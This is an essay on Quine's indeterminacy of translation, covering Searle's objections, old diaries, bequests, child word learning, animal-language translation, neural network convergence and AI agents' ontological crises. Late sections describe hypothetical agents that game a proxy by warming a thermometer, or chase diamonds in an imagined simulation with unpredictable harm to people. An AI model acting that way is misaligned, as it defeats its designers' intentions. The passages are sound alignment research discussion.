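In *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person*, first published in 1987, the American philosopher John Searle describes Quine as starting with only the stimulation of people's nerve endings and the sounds they are disposed to make in response. Searle accepts that these facts alone do not determine whether a speaker means "rabbit" or "rabbit stage". But the same would then be true of Searle's own speech, so there would be no difference for him between meaning a rabbit and meaning a rabbit stage. Because he knows that there is a difference, Searle (2002),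 in *Consciousness and Language*, calls the argument a *reductio ad absurdum* of its behaviourist premises, meaning that it refutes them by deriving something absurd from them.

The lecture handout *Objections to Quine and Davidson* (2020) reports one of Searle's examples. John says in English, "There's a rabbit there." Henri translates this into French as a remark about a rabbit stage, and Pierre translates it as a remark about a rabbit part. Searle says that both are wrong about what John meant. Quine compared meaning to motion, which is always relative to a frame of reference. Searle replies that choosing a frame leaves out nothing about a car's speed, but Henri and Pierre have each chosen a translation manual and still left out what John meant. The handout answers that people once felt just as sure about motion, and that it would be mad to list one's speed in two frames and then insist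 on knowing one's real speed.

Searle also argued that if Quine were right, we couldn't understand his thesis, because to do so we have to recognise a difference between "rabbit" and "rabbit stage". Gregory, in *Indeterminacy and the Data of Introspection*, replies that a behaviourist can allow for this difference, because the choice between the two terms affects how a translator must treat plurals and words like "same". For example, an English speaker who watches a rabbit for an hour will say that she saw one rabbit and many rabbit stages. According to Gregory, when Searle looks inward he finds only his own disposition to translate English into itself word for word.

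Searle had anticipated the appeal to face value and called it "counterfeit" if it suggests differences that aren't found in behaviour. Gregory answers that something can be counterfeit only if there is a genuine version, so Searle is assuming the determinate meanings he set out to defend.

Searle can't win the argument just by stating what he knows. Quine would also say that "Tabitha" denotes the cat and not everything except the cat. A proxy function reinterprets "denotes" along with the other words, so the sentence stays true under the new interpretation. Searle therefore has to point to something in his knowledge besides his readiness to say such things. A mental picture of a rabbit isn't enough, because it is equally a picture of the rabbit's parts. But Quine's argument depends on the premise that only dispositions to public behaviour count towards meaning, and Searle rejects that premise.

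### What a speaker has authority over

Other critics made similar complaints. Simon Blackburn wrote in 1984 that an outsider may find his words indeterminate, but that for him and his fellow speakers there is "no shadow of indeterminacy to be seen" (quoted in Hossein Khani's *Quine and First-Person Authority*). Hans-Johann Glock argued in 2003 that the difference between knowing what I mean and knowing what you mean is part of our concept of meaning, so if Quine gives up that difference, he is no longer talking about meaning as people ordinarily understand it. Hossein Khani replies that Quine never claimed to be, since he wanted to undermine the ordinary notion.

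Peter Hylton defended Quine in 2007 by arguing that indeterminacy arises only when we translate, and that we aren't translating when we simply use our language. He added that Quine can allow that we often know what we are about to do. On this account, knowing our own language means having certain dispositions, and we can have them without consulting a translation manual.

Hossein Khani objects that Quine said the regress ends "in practice", not that our own words have determinate meanings. He also cites Quine's 1969 remark that "radical translation begins at home". His objection seems right about the facts, but it doesn't refute Hylton's point about use. English can be translated into itself in odd ways, whether or not anyone does so, but a person who asks for a rabbit stew isn't translating.

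Hossein Khani's own account of the speaker's authority comes from the British philosopher P. F. Strawson. On this account, we say what other people mean on the basis of what they do, but we say what we mean without observing our own behaviour. Mastering the word "mean" requires learning to use it in both ways. This is compatible with indeterminacy because it doesn't require a hidden meaning for the speaker to inspect. Davidson found it strange that we should trust a claim more when it has no evidence behind it. Strawson's account describes our practice of taking speakers at their word, but it doesn't show that there is exactly one thing they know when they tell us what they mean.

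### One paradox fewer and one problem more

George (2014), in *Quine's Indeterminacy*, considers a sharper version of the worry, in which Smith speaks English just as Quine does. Quine holds that we could correctly take Smith's word "rabbit" to refer to something other than rabbits, and he grants that Smith can say the same about Quine's word. Yet Quine insists that his own word refers to rabbits.

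George thinks this looks like a contradiction only if we misread claims about reference. "This man is the father of that child" describes a natural relation between two people. For Quine, "Smith's word refers to rabbits" means only that a good translation manual pairs Smith's word with our word "rabbit", and there may be several good manuals. When Quine talks about his own words, he has no pairing to make. He can imagine being Smith and translating the words of a man called Quine in some perverse way, but he would then be speaking Smith's language and taking *its* words at face value. To doubt all of his words at once, he would have to stand outside every language, and George agrees with Quine that nobody can inquire into anything from there.

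This answers the charge that Quine is inconsistent, but it doesn't answer Searle's complaint, because Searle can accept that Quine's view is consistent and still say that it omits something he knows.

George then raises the separate problem of what makes a sound or gesture a case of assent, since Quine's evidence consists of the occasions on which speakers assent or dissent.

- It can't be inner agreement, because Quine allows only public evidence.
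- Quine once suggested that it was the activation of certain muscle fibres. But people can't usually see one another's muscle fibres, and these needn't match from person to person, let alone from people to Martians.
- The linguist's test of echoing a villager's remarks helps her find assent, but it doesn't say what she has found.
- Assent might be whatever a correct manual translates as "yes". But in Quine's earlier theory, a correct manual is one that matches stimulus meanings, and he defined stimulus meaning in terms of assent, so this is circular.

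Quine later judged a translation manual by whether it makes for smooth conversation, and this standard avoids the circle. George objects that Quine never said what smoothness is, so we have no reason to believe that several conflicting manuals would achieve it. This is a serious problem for anyone who presents indeterminacy as an established result. But it doesn't support the view that meaning is determinate, because without a neutral description of the evidence we can't show that only one manual fits it either.

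### Reading an old diary

Taking her own words at face value settles only what a person's words refer to in the language she is using now. George calls the words that Quine would look back on from a new language his "former" words, and says that any real question about them is a question about translation. The same applies to the words in a person's old diary when she reads it later.

Suppose a retired astronomer finds an entry from 1955: "The new computer arrived late, with wet hair." In those days a computer could be a person who did calculations for a living. The entry is absurd if "computer" has its current meaning, so she translates it as "person who calculates". She leaves most of the other words unchanged, which is also a way of translating them, and it usually works so well that nobody notices.

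The astronomer may find it harder to tell whether her younger self used a word differently or had an odd belief. Quine saw no sharp boundary between the two. He advised looking at many sentences that contain the word and comparing them with similar sentences that don't. We can ask a living speaker about new sentences of our choosing, but the astronomer has only the entries she happened to write and what she remembers.

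A person can't remember a distinction she hadn't yet drawn. In another invented diary, ten-year-old Mira writes, "One day I will stand at the North Pole." She thinks of the pole as the place where the rod comes out of her globe and also as the place her compass would lead her to. She doesn't know that these places are hundreds of kilometres apart. At forty she can afford one trip, and she wants to keep her promise.

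Mira's difficulty differs somewhat from Quine's. His rival translation manuals fit everything a speaker is disposed to say, whereas Mira's dispositions may have left open what she wished for. Searle could believe in determinate meanings and still accept that a child's wish was incomplete. By contrast, a proxy function would reinterpret her wish without giving her any reason to board a different plane.

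### Three ways to settle what she wanted

Mira could read her old words as she would use them now. As an adult she uses "the North Pole" for the end of the earth's axis, so she should go there. She can add that other English speakers already used the phrase that way when she was ten, which matters if Soames is right that reference depends partly on how people introduced a word. From this she learns what her sentence referred to, but she may have wanted something else. Perhaps she spent that whole summer following the compass needle and hardly looked at the globe.

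Mira could also read later knowledge into the entry. Quine borrowed the phrase "conceptual retrojection" for the related mistake of denying that a simple report was ever a plain observation because its words now also appear in scientific theories. Mira would make a similar mistake if she concluded that at ten she must have been thinking of the earth's axis because she can't think of the pole without it now.

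Taking a word at face value doesn't work at all if Mira no longer uses it. Suppose the diary says "the Tip", a name that she and her brother made up and later forgot. Leaving the name unchanged doesn't translate it into anything she now says.

Another answer is that there is no fact about which pole she wanted until she chooses. Quine's black swan example suggests this. Someone who has called only white birds swans may be undecided about whether to call a black one a swan, and may have to settle the matter by convention. Quine took a similar view of much larger changes. He said that whether we have gained "new insight into existence" or applied an old term in a new way is a question of terminology.

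But Mira can't choose just anything. Visiting a pub called the North Pole wouldn't keep her promise. If she is entirely free to choose between the two poles, she can pick the cheaper trip, and the promise doesn't help her decide which one to visit. A decision at forty also can't change what she wanted at ten, and at most it settles what she will now count as keeping her promise.

The third answer is that the facts depend on how her younger self would have responded if someone had told her about the two poles. This should appeal to Quine, because dispositions are facts about a speaker even when nothing triggers them. If she would have said at once that she meant the one on the globe, that is what she wanted. But her reply might have depended on how she found out.

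| How ten-year-old Mira learns about the two poles | What she would have replied |
|---|---|
| Her uncle lends her a compass and says that it leads to a different place from the one on the globe | "Then I want to go where the needle goes" |
| Her teacher spins a globe and says that compasses are slightly misleading | "Then I want the real one, on the globe" |
| Her brother asks which of the two she had meant all along | "I didn't know there were two" |

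The diary doesn't determine which of these conversations is the right test. Her reply might also be a new decision, like the one about the black swan, rather than a report of what she already wanted. Asking her to think for longer doesn't help much, because the more she learns, the more she becomes someone with different wishes. Her imagined replies also need translating. That is easy with "yes" and "no", but George's problem returns when the speaker is less like her interpreter.

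Still, some answers would be the same in every conversation. She would always have rejected the pub and wanted to travel to the far north, so those parts of her wish were determinate. Lewis's cautious treatment of tied interpretations gives the same result, since it attributes to her only what those interpretations have in common. If the fair ways of asking lead to different replies about which pole she wanted, that question is open, and it is the only one she has to decide. Her reasons may narrow it further; for example, if she wrote that she wanted to be where every direction is south, only one of the poles will do.

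### Promises in a vocabulary nobody uses

A person, an institution or a machine can face Mira's problem when it must pursue a goal stated in terms it has given up. Suppose a founder in 1750 left money to a hospital "for the cure of dropsy". Dropsy meant swelling caused by fluid in the body. Doctors now trace such swelling to several conditions, including heart, kidney and liver disease, and no longer treat dropsy as one illness.

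If the trustees take the word at face value, they may end up paying to drain fluid while the disease that causes it goes untreated. If they treat its meaning as open until they choose one, they could spend everything on whichever department they already favour and call it the founder's wish. So they do better to ask what he would have said. If he had been told that dropsy has several causes, he would probably have wanted to help patients with any of them, since he left the money to cure people and had no view about whether their kidneys were at fault.

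But they might also have had to tell him that heavy drinking can cause the liver disease. He might then have excluded those patients, or included them after hearing how hard it is to stop drinking. His will doesn't specify which conversation to imagine. The trustees can honour him by treating heart and kidney patients, but if they also decide to treat the drinkers, they should record that decision as their own.

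## Why do translators agree in practice?

People who learn the same foreign language separately usually translate most of it alike. Dolan thought this needed an explanation, and he doubted that inborn ways of organising language could provide one. Quine explains it by something inborn but simpler, people's tendency to find the same things similar.

### A shared sense of similarity

Quine argued that nobody could learn anything without a tendency to find some things more similar than others. Suppose a child says "rabbit" when a rabbit hops past, and her mother smiles. The smile encourages her to say the word again on similar occasions. But any two occasions are similar in some way, if only because both happen in the morning or involve something brown. If the child found all later occasions equally similar to the first, she would be just as ready to say "rabbit" at the sight of a teapot. So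 she must have this tendency before anyone teaches her anything.

In his 1969 essay "Natural Kinds", Quine traced this sense of similarity to evolution. An animal that falls ill after eating a red berry is safer avoiding other red berries, and animals that group things in useful ways are more likely to survive and breed. Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012) reproduces a passage in which he calls it "one of man's animal endowments". He adds that it changes as a person matures, and that scientists eventually replace it with their own standards. For example, a child may group whales with fish, while a zoologist groups them with cows.

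By the 1990s, Quine no longer required the linguist and the villager to share stimulation, so he needed another explanation of why the villager says "Gavagai" on the occasions when the linguist would say "Rabbit". In "Progress on Two Fronts" (1996) and other late papers, he explained this by a preestablished harmony between people's standards of similarity. The phrase comes from the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who thought God had arranged in advance for minds and bodies to correspond without affecting each other. Quine attributed the harmony to natural selection instead. If two scenes seem similar to the linguist, they will usually seem similar to the villager too, because both inherited a sense of similarity that had served their ancestors well.

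The claim is that the linguist and the villager each compare one scene with another, and their comparisons come out alike. It doesn't involve comparing the linguist's nerves with the villager's. Hubálek (2025) quotes a note in which Quine credits natural selection with dissolving "disparateness of neural input into a like output".

The linguist also relies on empathy. Quine compared our knack for imagining what someone else perceives to our ability to recognise faces we couldn't sketch or describe. He thought empathy still guides the linguist when she forms analytical hypotheses, although by then she is imagining the villagers' associations and grammatical habits rather than what they see.

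Quine thought translators could agree even if there were no fact about meaning to find. If a translator imposes about as much as she discovers, two translators who impose the same things will produce similar manuals. Similarly, two sailors taught the same constellations will connect the same stars, although no lines exist between those stars.

The explanation works best for sentences like "Gavagai", where a sense of similarity that all humans share may be enough to produce agreement. Two linguists who both translate the villagers' remark as "The soil in this field is exhausted" may agree because they both grew up hearing about soil. A linguist from a people who talk about tired ancestors might prefer the other manual. Agreement between translators with the same upbringing is therefore weak evidence that there is a fact about which translation is correct. Agreement between translators with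 very different upbringings would be better evidence, though Quine could still attribute it to the human nature they share.

### What children do with a new word

Psychologists have studied what children assume about new words, partly to test Quine's suggestion that young children don't at first distinguish words for objects, like "cup", from words for stuff, like "water". He thought they learn the difference along with the grammar that marks it in English, where people say "a cup" and "two cups" but "some water".

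Soja, Carey and Spelke (1991) tested this in *Ontological Categories Guide Young Children's Inductions of Word Meaning*. They taught two-year-olds a made-up name for something unfamiliar, either a solid object or a substance that doesn't hold its shape, such as a cream. They then asked the children which of two other things had the same name. One matched the original in shape but not material, and the other in material but not shape.

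The children applied a solid object's name to things that matched it in shape and number, and a substance's name to things made of the same material, regardless of shape or number. They did so whether or not they had learned the relevant grammar, and whether the experimenter's wording suggested an object or a substance. Their choices did not follow the same pattern when the experimenters asked for a match without giving a name. These results count against Quine's suggestion, since the children distinguished objects from substances before they had the grammar from which they were supposed to learn the distinction.

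But English-speaking two-year-olds have already heard a great deal of English. Imai and Gentner (1997), in *A Cross-Linguistic Study of Early Word Meaning*, therefore compared speakers of English and Japanese at ages two, two and a half, four, and as adults. Japanese grammar doesn't divide nouns for inanimate things into those like "cup" and those like "water". The experimenters used three kinds of things:

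- complex objects, such as a wooden whisk
- simple objects, such as a kidney-shaped piece of paraffin wax
- substances, such as sand arranged in an S-shape

By the age of two, English and Japanese speakers both treated names for complex objects differently from names for substances. But English speakers were more likely to extend the name of a simple object to other things of the same shape. So children seem to make some distinction between objects and substances whatever language they are learning, while their language affects where they draw it.

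Part of the preference for shape may also be learned. In *The Importance of Shape in Early Lexical Learning* (1988), Landau, Smith and Jones found that two- and three-year-olds extended a new name to objects of the same shape even when size or texture differed. The preference was weaker when no name was involved. For *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention* (2002), Smith and colleagues spent several weeks teaching 17-month-olds the names of several groups of objects, each group with its own shape. They reported that the children then extended other new names by shape too, which children don't usually do at that age.

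These experiments support Quine's view that learners agree because they generalise in similar ways, though they also suggest that experience strengthens some of the shared habits. The experiments don't settle what the words refer to. Suppose a child hears "blicket" used of a wooden whisk and then chooses a plastic whisk over some pieces of wood. She evidently doesn't take "blicket" to mean wood. But she would also choose the plastic whisk if she took the word to mean an undetached part of a whisk.

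A psychologist could reply that children plainly keep track of whole objects, so the simplest explanation is that they take the word to name one. Quine agreed with much of this. He called bodies "our primordial reifications", the first things we learn to treat as objects, and he thought they were rooted in innate similarities. He also thought it would be gratuitous to replace them with proxies, and claimed only that someone could do so without conflicting with any evidence.

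### Speakers who share much less with us

Sperm whales navigate by sonar, so a linguist can't easily imagine how they perceive the sea. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) asked when someone could translate a language like theirs without bilinguals or existing translations.

1. Collect many texts in the unknown language.
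2. List the candidate translators. Each is a rule that pairs every text with a different English text.
3. Use a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to text, to measure how plausible each English text is. GPT-3, an early model of this kind, rated "The calf nursed from its mother" over 1,000 times likelier than the same sentence with "father".
4. Choose the candidate whose translations are, taken together, the most plausible.

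They illustrate the idea with three Welsh sentences: "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". Suppose we don't know any Welsh, but we know that sharks eat sharks, sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring and herring eat tiny crustaceans. "Bwytaodd" is in every sentence, so it probably means "eat". "Siarc" occurs twice in one sentence, and sharks are the only animals on our list that eat their own kind, so it probably means "shark". That makes "eog" salmon and "bennog" herring.

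Goldwasser and colleagues also proved how well the method works in a simplified model of this situation. Let *n* be the number of animals that English speakers have facts about, and *r* the number that the unknown language mentions. Let *d* be the average number of facts about each animal, *m* the number of foreign sentences we have collected, and *α* a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the two groups' facts agree. With at least 99 per cent probability, the share of sentences that the chosen translator gets wrong is at most a constant times

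log *n* / (*α*²*d*) + (1/*α*) × √(*r* log *n* / *m*).

Collecting four times as many sentences halves the second term, but the first term stays the same however many we collect. The first term shrinks if speakers have more facts about each animal, because a wrong translation then has more chances to clash with something. It also depends on common ground, and halving *α* quadruples it. So a rich language may be translatable even if its speakers share little with us. Goldwasser and colleagues tested their results in simulations with small artificial languages. In one set of tests, the foreign language mentioned nine animals and English ten.

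A second model makes no assumptions about the structure of the foreign language. In this model, accurate translation requires a translator whose description is short compared with that of the language itself. There are fewer short rules than long ones, so considering only short rules lowers the chance that a wrong one will produce plausible English by luck. Simplicity counts as evidence here, but only because the correct translator is assumed to be among the candidates.

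Quine would question that assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues define a correct translation by imagining a mermaid who is fluent in both English and the whales' language. But a second mermaid, equally fluent in both, might match their sentences differently, as Quine's two bilinguals do.

They consider how a wrong translator might try to avoid detection. Suppose a whale says it just came back from the reef, where there were a lot of sea turtles. One bad translator changes "reef" to "ocean basin" only in the first paragraph, so the text no longer makes sense as a whole, while another makes the same change throughout.

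| Translation | Probability that GPT-3 gave the English text |
|---|---|
| "Reef" throughout | about 10⁻²² |
| "Ocean basin" in the first paragraph, "reef" in the second | about 10⁻²⁶ |
| "Ocean basin" throughout | about 10⁻²⁵ |

The consistent mistake is more probable than the inconsistent one, but still about 1,000 times less probable than the correct translation, presumably because turtles don't live in the deep ocean. The bad translator could change "turtle" too, but Goldwasser and colleagues expect it to get caught eventually in its "web of deceit".

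This is a good reason to doubt that rival manuals are easy to find. It doesn't show that there are none, because the rival manuals Quine describes would have to make compensating changes across the whole language. The method also judges plausibility by what English speakers write. A language model would probably rate exhausted soil as more plausible than tired ancestors, whatever the villagers believed, so the method imposes outside expectations on the speakers, just as a linguist does.

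Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest that two beings could talk through an erroneous translator and both find the conversation natural. If it stayed natural whatever they said and did, Quine would ask what makes the translator erroneous.

### When structure leaves only one match

In the Welsh example, we matched words by their places in a pattern. Whether a pattern allows only one match depends on its symmetries, which are the ways of rearranging its items that preserve every relation between them.

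If the villagers' words can be matched one to one with English words so that every relation is preserved, the match is unique if and only if the villagers' pattern has no symmetry except leaving every word in place. Suppose *f* and *g* are two different matches. Going from the villagers' words to English by *f* and back by *g* moves at least one word and preserves every relation, so the pattern has another symmetry. Conversely, if the pattern has another symmetry, applying it and then *f* gives a second match.

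If three animals eat one another in a circle, for example, turning the circle doesn't change who eats whom, so it can be matched with another such circle in three ways. A pattern without symmetries can also fit into a larger one in more than one place. Goldwasser and colleagues mention that repeated triangles can cause such ambiguities, which further listening would not remove. But they show that these ambiguities become rare in sufficiently complex languages.

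The same question arises for neural networks, the programs behind modern AI. An embedding model is a network that turns a text into a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in space. Texts with similar meanings get points close together. Two models may put the same text in different places, so we can ask whether the distances between points are enough to match one model's points to the other's.

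In this invented example, a model places four texts, A to D, on a flat surface. A second model produces the same arrangement, perhaps turned or flipped over, but without labels on the points. There are 24 ways to match four points with four others.

| A | B | C | D | Matches that preserve every distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | 8 |
| (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | 2 |
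| (2, 0) | (0, 3) | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | 1 |

The first arrangement is a square, which has eight symmetries. In the second, we can still swap B and D. In the third, all six distances are different, so only one match is possible.

The result changes if we know only which point is nearest to which. In the third arrangement, A's nearest point is D, B's is C, and C and D are nearest to each other. We can swap A with B and C with D without changing these relations, so there are two matches again.

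### Do neural networks converge?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola reported that networks represent things more similarly as they become larger and more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text. They suggested that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, went further and built a program, vec2vec, that translates between embedding models without any matched examples. They gave it points from two models that had processed different texts, usually a million short passages each. The program learned to satisfy three main requirements:

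- The translated points should be hard to tell apart from the second model's real points.
- A point should return to where it began after translation out and back.
- Pairs of points should be about as similar after translation as before.

The second requirement isn't enough by itself, because a translator that scrambled every text could unscramble it on the way back. When Jha and colleagues removed either the second or the third requirement in a test on one pair of models, translation failed almost completely.

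The measure of success was how often the translated point was closer to the correct text than to any of the other 8,191 candidates. GTE, GTR and Granite are text models, while CLIP learned partly from images.

| Translation | Texts | Correct text came first |
|---|---|---|
| GTE to GTR | Questions and Wikipedia answers | 91% |
| GTE to GTR | Medical records | 12% |
| Granite to CLIP | Questions and Wikipedia answers | 35% |
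| GTE to CLIP | Questions and Wikipedia answers | under 1% |

The first result is impressive, since random guessing would succeed about once in 8,000 attempts. It suggests that the two models arrange ordinary texts in similar patterns with few symmetries. But the program had trained on the same kind of texts, and it did much worse on medical records. It was also unreliable across 15 training runs with different random starting points, reaching 80 per cent accuracy 14 times for two closely related models but only three times for two unrelated ones. The failures don't prove that rival translations existed, because the training may have got stuck.

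*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives a mathematical result about when networks should converge. It concerns networks that learn from pairs of inputs which their designers treat as two views of one thing. If two networks learn from different kinds of data, but their pairs relate the same states of the world, then under certain conditions they learn the same representation "up to a rotation". If each pair is instead an observation and a distorted copy of it, what a network learns depends on its kind of data. Like Quine's innate standards, the pairs determine what a network treats as similar before it learns anything else.

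A rotation preserves every distance between points, so someone who has both representations still has to work out which rotation connects them. They can do this from the shape of the points alone only if the shape has no symmetries that make several rotations fit about equally well. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) reports finding such rotations between different people's brain responses to natural images, without using any matched examples. Quine would most expect agreement here, because humans have similar brains and lives.

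Other researchers doubt that networks converge as much as Huh and colleagues thought. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons why larger networks may seem more alike than they are. First, some measures of similarity give higher scores to representations with more dimensions, even when the representations are unrelated. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each offer 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers offer 2,304, so the deeper pair is more likely to get a high score by chance.

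Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling which image went with which caption and measuring how much similarity remained. They then compared 204 pairs of vision and language models. One common measure, which uses all the pairwise similarities together, correlated with the language models' ability at 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after. For a measure that checks only whether two networks give an item the same ten nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are close to one another, but not on the distances between them. The third arrangement of four points shows that more than one match can fit the neighbours when only one fits the distances.

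Researchers still disagree about how to describe the agreement that remains. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, rank possible standards of agreement from weak to strong, and argue that Huh and colleagues claimed to meet one of the strongest but had evidence for only one of the weakest. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that comparisons like Gröger's change both the scale of the pattern and the kind of feature measured at once.

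Some of the similarity may also come from how people build the networks. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models were more alike before training (a score of 0.864) than after it (0.612). An untrained network has learned nothing about reality, so its similarity to other networks must come from something else, such as their shared design.

Even a perfect and unique match between two networks would not show what either represents. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make this point with a problem from Fodor. Suppose a network enters a certain state whenever it receives a picture of a dog, and sometimes when it receives a picture of a horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs, in which case the network makes mistakes about horses, or it might represent anything that looks a certain way, in which case the network makes none.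 If a second network had a matching state that occurred in response to the same pictures, the same two interpretations would fit it equally well.

Landau and Keren suggest looking at how the rest of the system uses the state, and at how the system learned to use it that way. If a network's later stages use the state to decide whether to throw a stick, that is some reason to think the state represents dogs. Quine could answer that using a proxy function to reinterpret "dog", "stick" and "throw" together would leave the state's role unchanged.

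## What becomes of a goal when the agent's model of the world changes?

An artificial agent faces an ontological crisis when a new model of the world replaces the one in which an engineer stated its goal. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move in the agent's classical model, but atoms aren't clearly defined objects in the quantum model that replaces it, so it is no longer obvious how to apply the goal.

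An engineer could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which both models predict. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because engineers care about what happens in the world, and a reading is only a proxy for that. An agent whose goal is a certain temperature reading might warm the thermometer instead of the room.

### Two models and a bridge

De Blanc's method works for models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent gets a sensor reading. A model therefore consists of a table Tˣ for each action x, which gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a single table A, which gives the probability of each reading in each state. The old model's tables are T₀ˣ and A₀, and the new model's are T₁ˣ and A₁. The agent keeps the same body, so the possible actions and readings are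 the same in both models.

The utility function U scores the states of the old model. To score a state s of the new model, de Blanc uses a bridge φ that maps new states to old ones, and gives s the utility U(φ(s)). A bridge may also assign probabilities to several old states for a single new state, whose utility is then the average of the old states' utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

He wanted the bridge to depend only on the structure of the two models, whatever names their states have. If the models have nearly the same structure, it should come close to matching each state with its counterpart. He therefore added a map ψ from old states to new ones, and tested how well each model could do the other's predicting:

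1. Start in a new state and use φ to translate it into the old model.
2. Use the old model to predict the result of an action.
3. Translate the result back with ψ and compare it with the new model's own prediction.
4. Do the same in the opposite direction, and also compare the sensor readings that the two models predict.

The best φ and ψ are those that make the total mismatch smallest:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

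Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the states. It measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero if they are the same.

### A corridor that is longer than expected

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

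De Blanc's program started with random maps and improved them in small steps. Different runs ended with different maps, and this was the best from ten runs. The last column adds a second goal, which he didn't consider.

| New square | Old square it corresponds to | Utility if the goal was old square 4 | Utility if the goal was old square 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 | about 0.5 |
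| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With the original goal, the agent goes to the right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc thought someone could conceivably argue for square 4, since the corridor is longer than the agent had believed.

The second goal is harder to carry over. In the old model, square 2 was one step from the left end and two steps from the right end. In the new model, square 2 is still one step from the left end, but square 3 is two steps from the right end. The bridge sends the agent to square 2. If the engineer wanted it to stand two steps from a socket at the right end, square 2 is the wrong square, and neither model's predictions would reveal the mistake.

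Even the best bridge makes some wrong predictions. In the new model, an agent that steps right from square 3 is certain to reach square 4. Translating into the old model and back gives square 4 a probability of only about 36 per cent, and square 5 about 50 per cent. No bridge can avoid all such errors, because the old model has only four squares to represent the new model's five. De Blanc himself called the method ad hoc and said that it takes too much computation for large models.

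### Identical rooms

The agent in the corridor can see the two ends and can tell the other squares apart by their distance from the ends. In a more symmetrical world, several bridges can be equally good. In an invented example, an agent lives in a ring of four rooms where its sensor always gives the same reading. It can move clockwise or anticlockwise, and its goal is to stand in room 1, where a patient it can't detect is asleep. Engineers then give it a new model of the same ring, with rooms A, B, C and D.

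Room 1 could correspond to A, with 2, 3 and 4 following clockwise as B, C and D. It could equally correspond to B, C or D, with the others following in the same order. All four bridges preserve every prediction, so de Blanc's criterion gives each a mismatch of zero. But each bridge sends the agent to a different room, and the patient is in only one of them. De Blanc required that names not matter, so the engineers can't use the names to choose. A program that starts from random maps could end up with any of the four bridges.

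If one room has a window that the sensor can detect, only one bridge still fits. A record that the agent was in room 1 at noon would also help, provided the new model includes the agent's location at noon. De Blanc's criterion does not use such records because it compares only the two models' tables.

### Diamonds

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, posed the related problem of how to build an agent that makes as much diamond as possible. He allowed the agent vast computing power and chose a goal that seems easy to define. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* measures diamond by the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. Even with this definition, the engineers may not know what carbon atoms are ultimately made of, or how to find them in a model the agent has built for itself.

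Arbital describes a hypothetical agent that considers only hypotheses on which the world consists of classical atoms, with no parts. It then sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics. It can't conclude that atoms have parts, because none of its hypotheses allow for that. The simplest remaining explanation is that an enormous computer, itself made of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling what the agent sees. So the agent tries to increase the amount of diamond in the world outside this computer, and what it would do to us in the process is hard to predict. Without a bridge, then, an agent may keep pursuing its old goal in whatever unlikely world still contains the old objects.

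Building a bridge can also raise new questions. Once the agent knows about neutrons, it can tell ordinary carbon from carbon-14, which forms the same chemical bonds but has two more neutrons. Does a diamond made of carbon-14 count? Arbital compares this to asking how much we should care about chimpanzees once we know that minds have parts and that chimpanzees have some of them. Any rule that redefines "person" in terms of those parts implies an answer. According to Arbital, such problems will probably arise long before an agent discovers new physics, because it may find a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

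A critic in the comments on that page argues that the problem arises only because the engineers in the diamond example write the goal into a fixed model by hand. On this view, an agent that learned from experience what "diamond" or "programmer" refers to could use the same method to find diamonds and programmers in its new model. This is a good reply for ordinary diamonds, but it helps less with carbon-14, because experience that never separated the two kinds of carbon gives no reason to include or exclude carbon-14.

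### When a translation is guaranteed

More recently, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask in *Natural Latents* which concepts are sure to survive a change of model. They begin with a problem they take from Quine, that models can make the same predictions with very different internal structures. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who predict the same two observations. Each explains the observations using a latent variable, a quantity in the model that isn't observed. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that Bob's latent variable determines hers, whatever model he uses.

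Wentworth and Lorell assume that each agent's latent variable explains the whole connection between the observations, so someone who knows its value learns nothing more about X₂ from X₁. Alice then has her guarantee if and only if her variable can also be worked out from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. They call such a variable a natural latent.

The proof has two halves. If X₁ and X₂ each determine Alice's variable, they share that information, and Bob's variable must contain everything they share. For the other half, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, because once he knows X₁, it gives him no further information about X₂. So X₁ must determine Alice's variable, and the same argument applies to X₂.

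Temperature passes this test in a gas at equilibrium, where either of two well-separated regions is enough to determine the temperature almost exactly, and the regions' other details are nearly independent once the temperature is known. It fails if the only evidence is two unreliable thermometers. Suppose Alice explains their readings by the temperature of the room, while Bob makes the same predictions by treating the second reading as a noisy copy of the first. Nothing in Bob's model determines the temperature in Alice's, so if her goal is to keep the room at 20 degrees, he can't translate that goal into his model.

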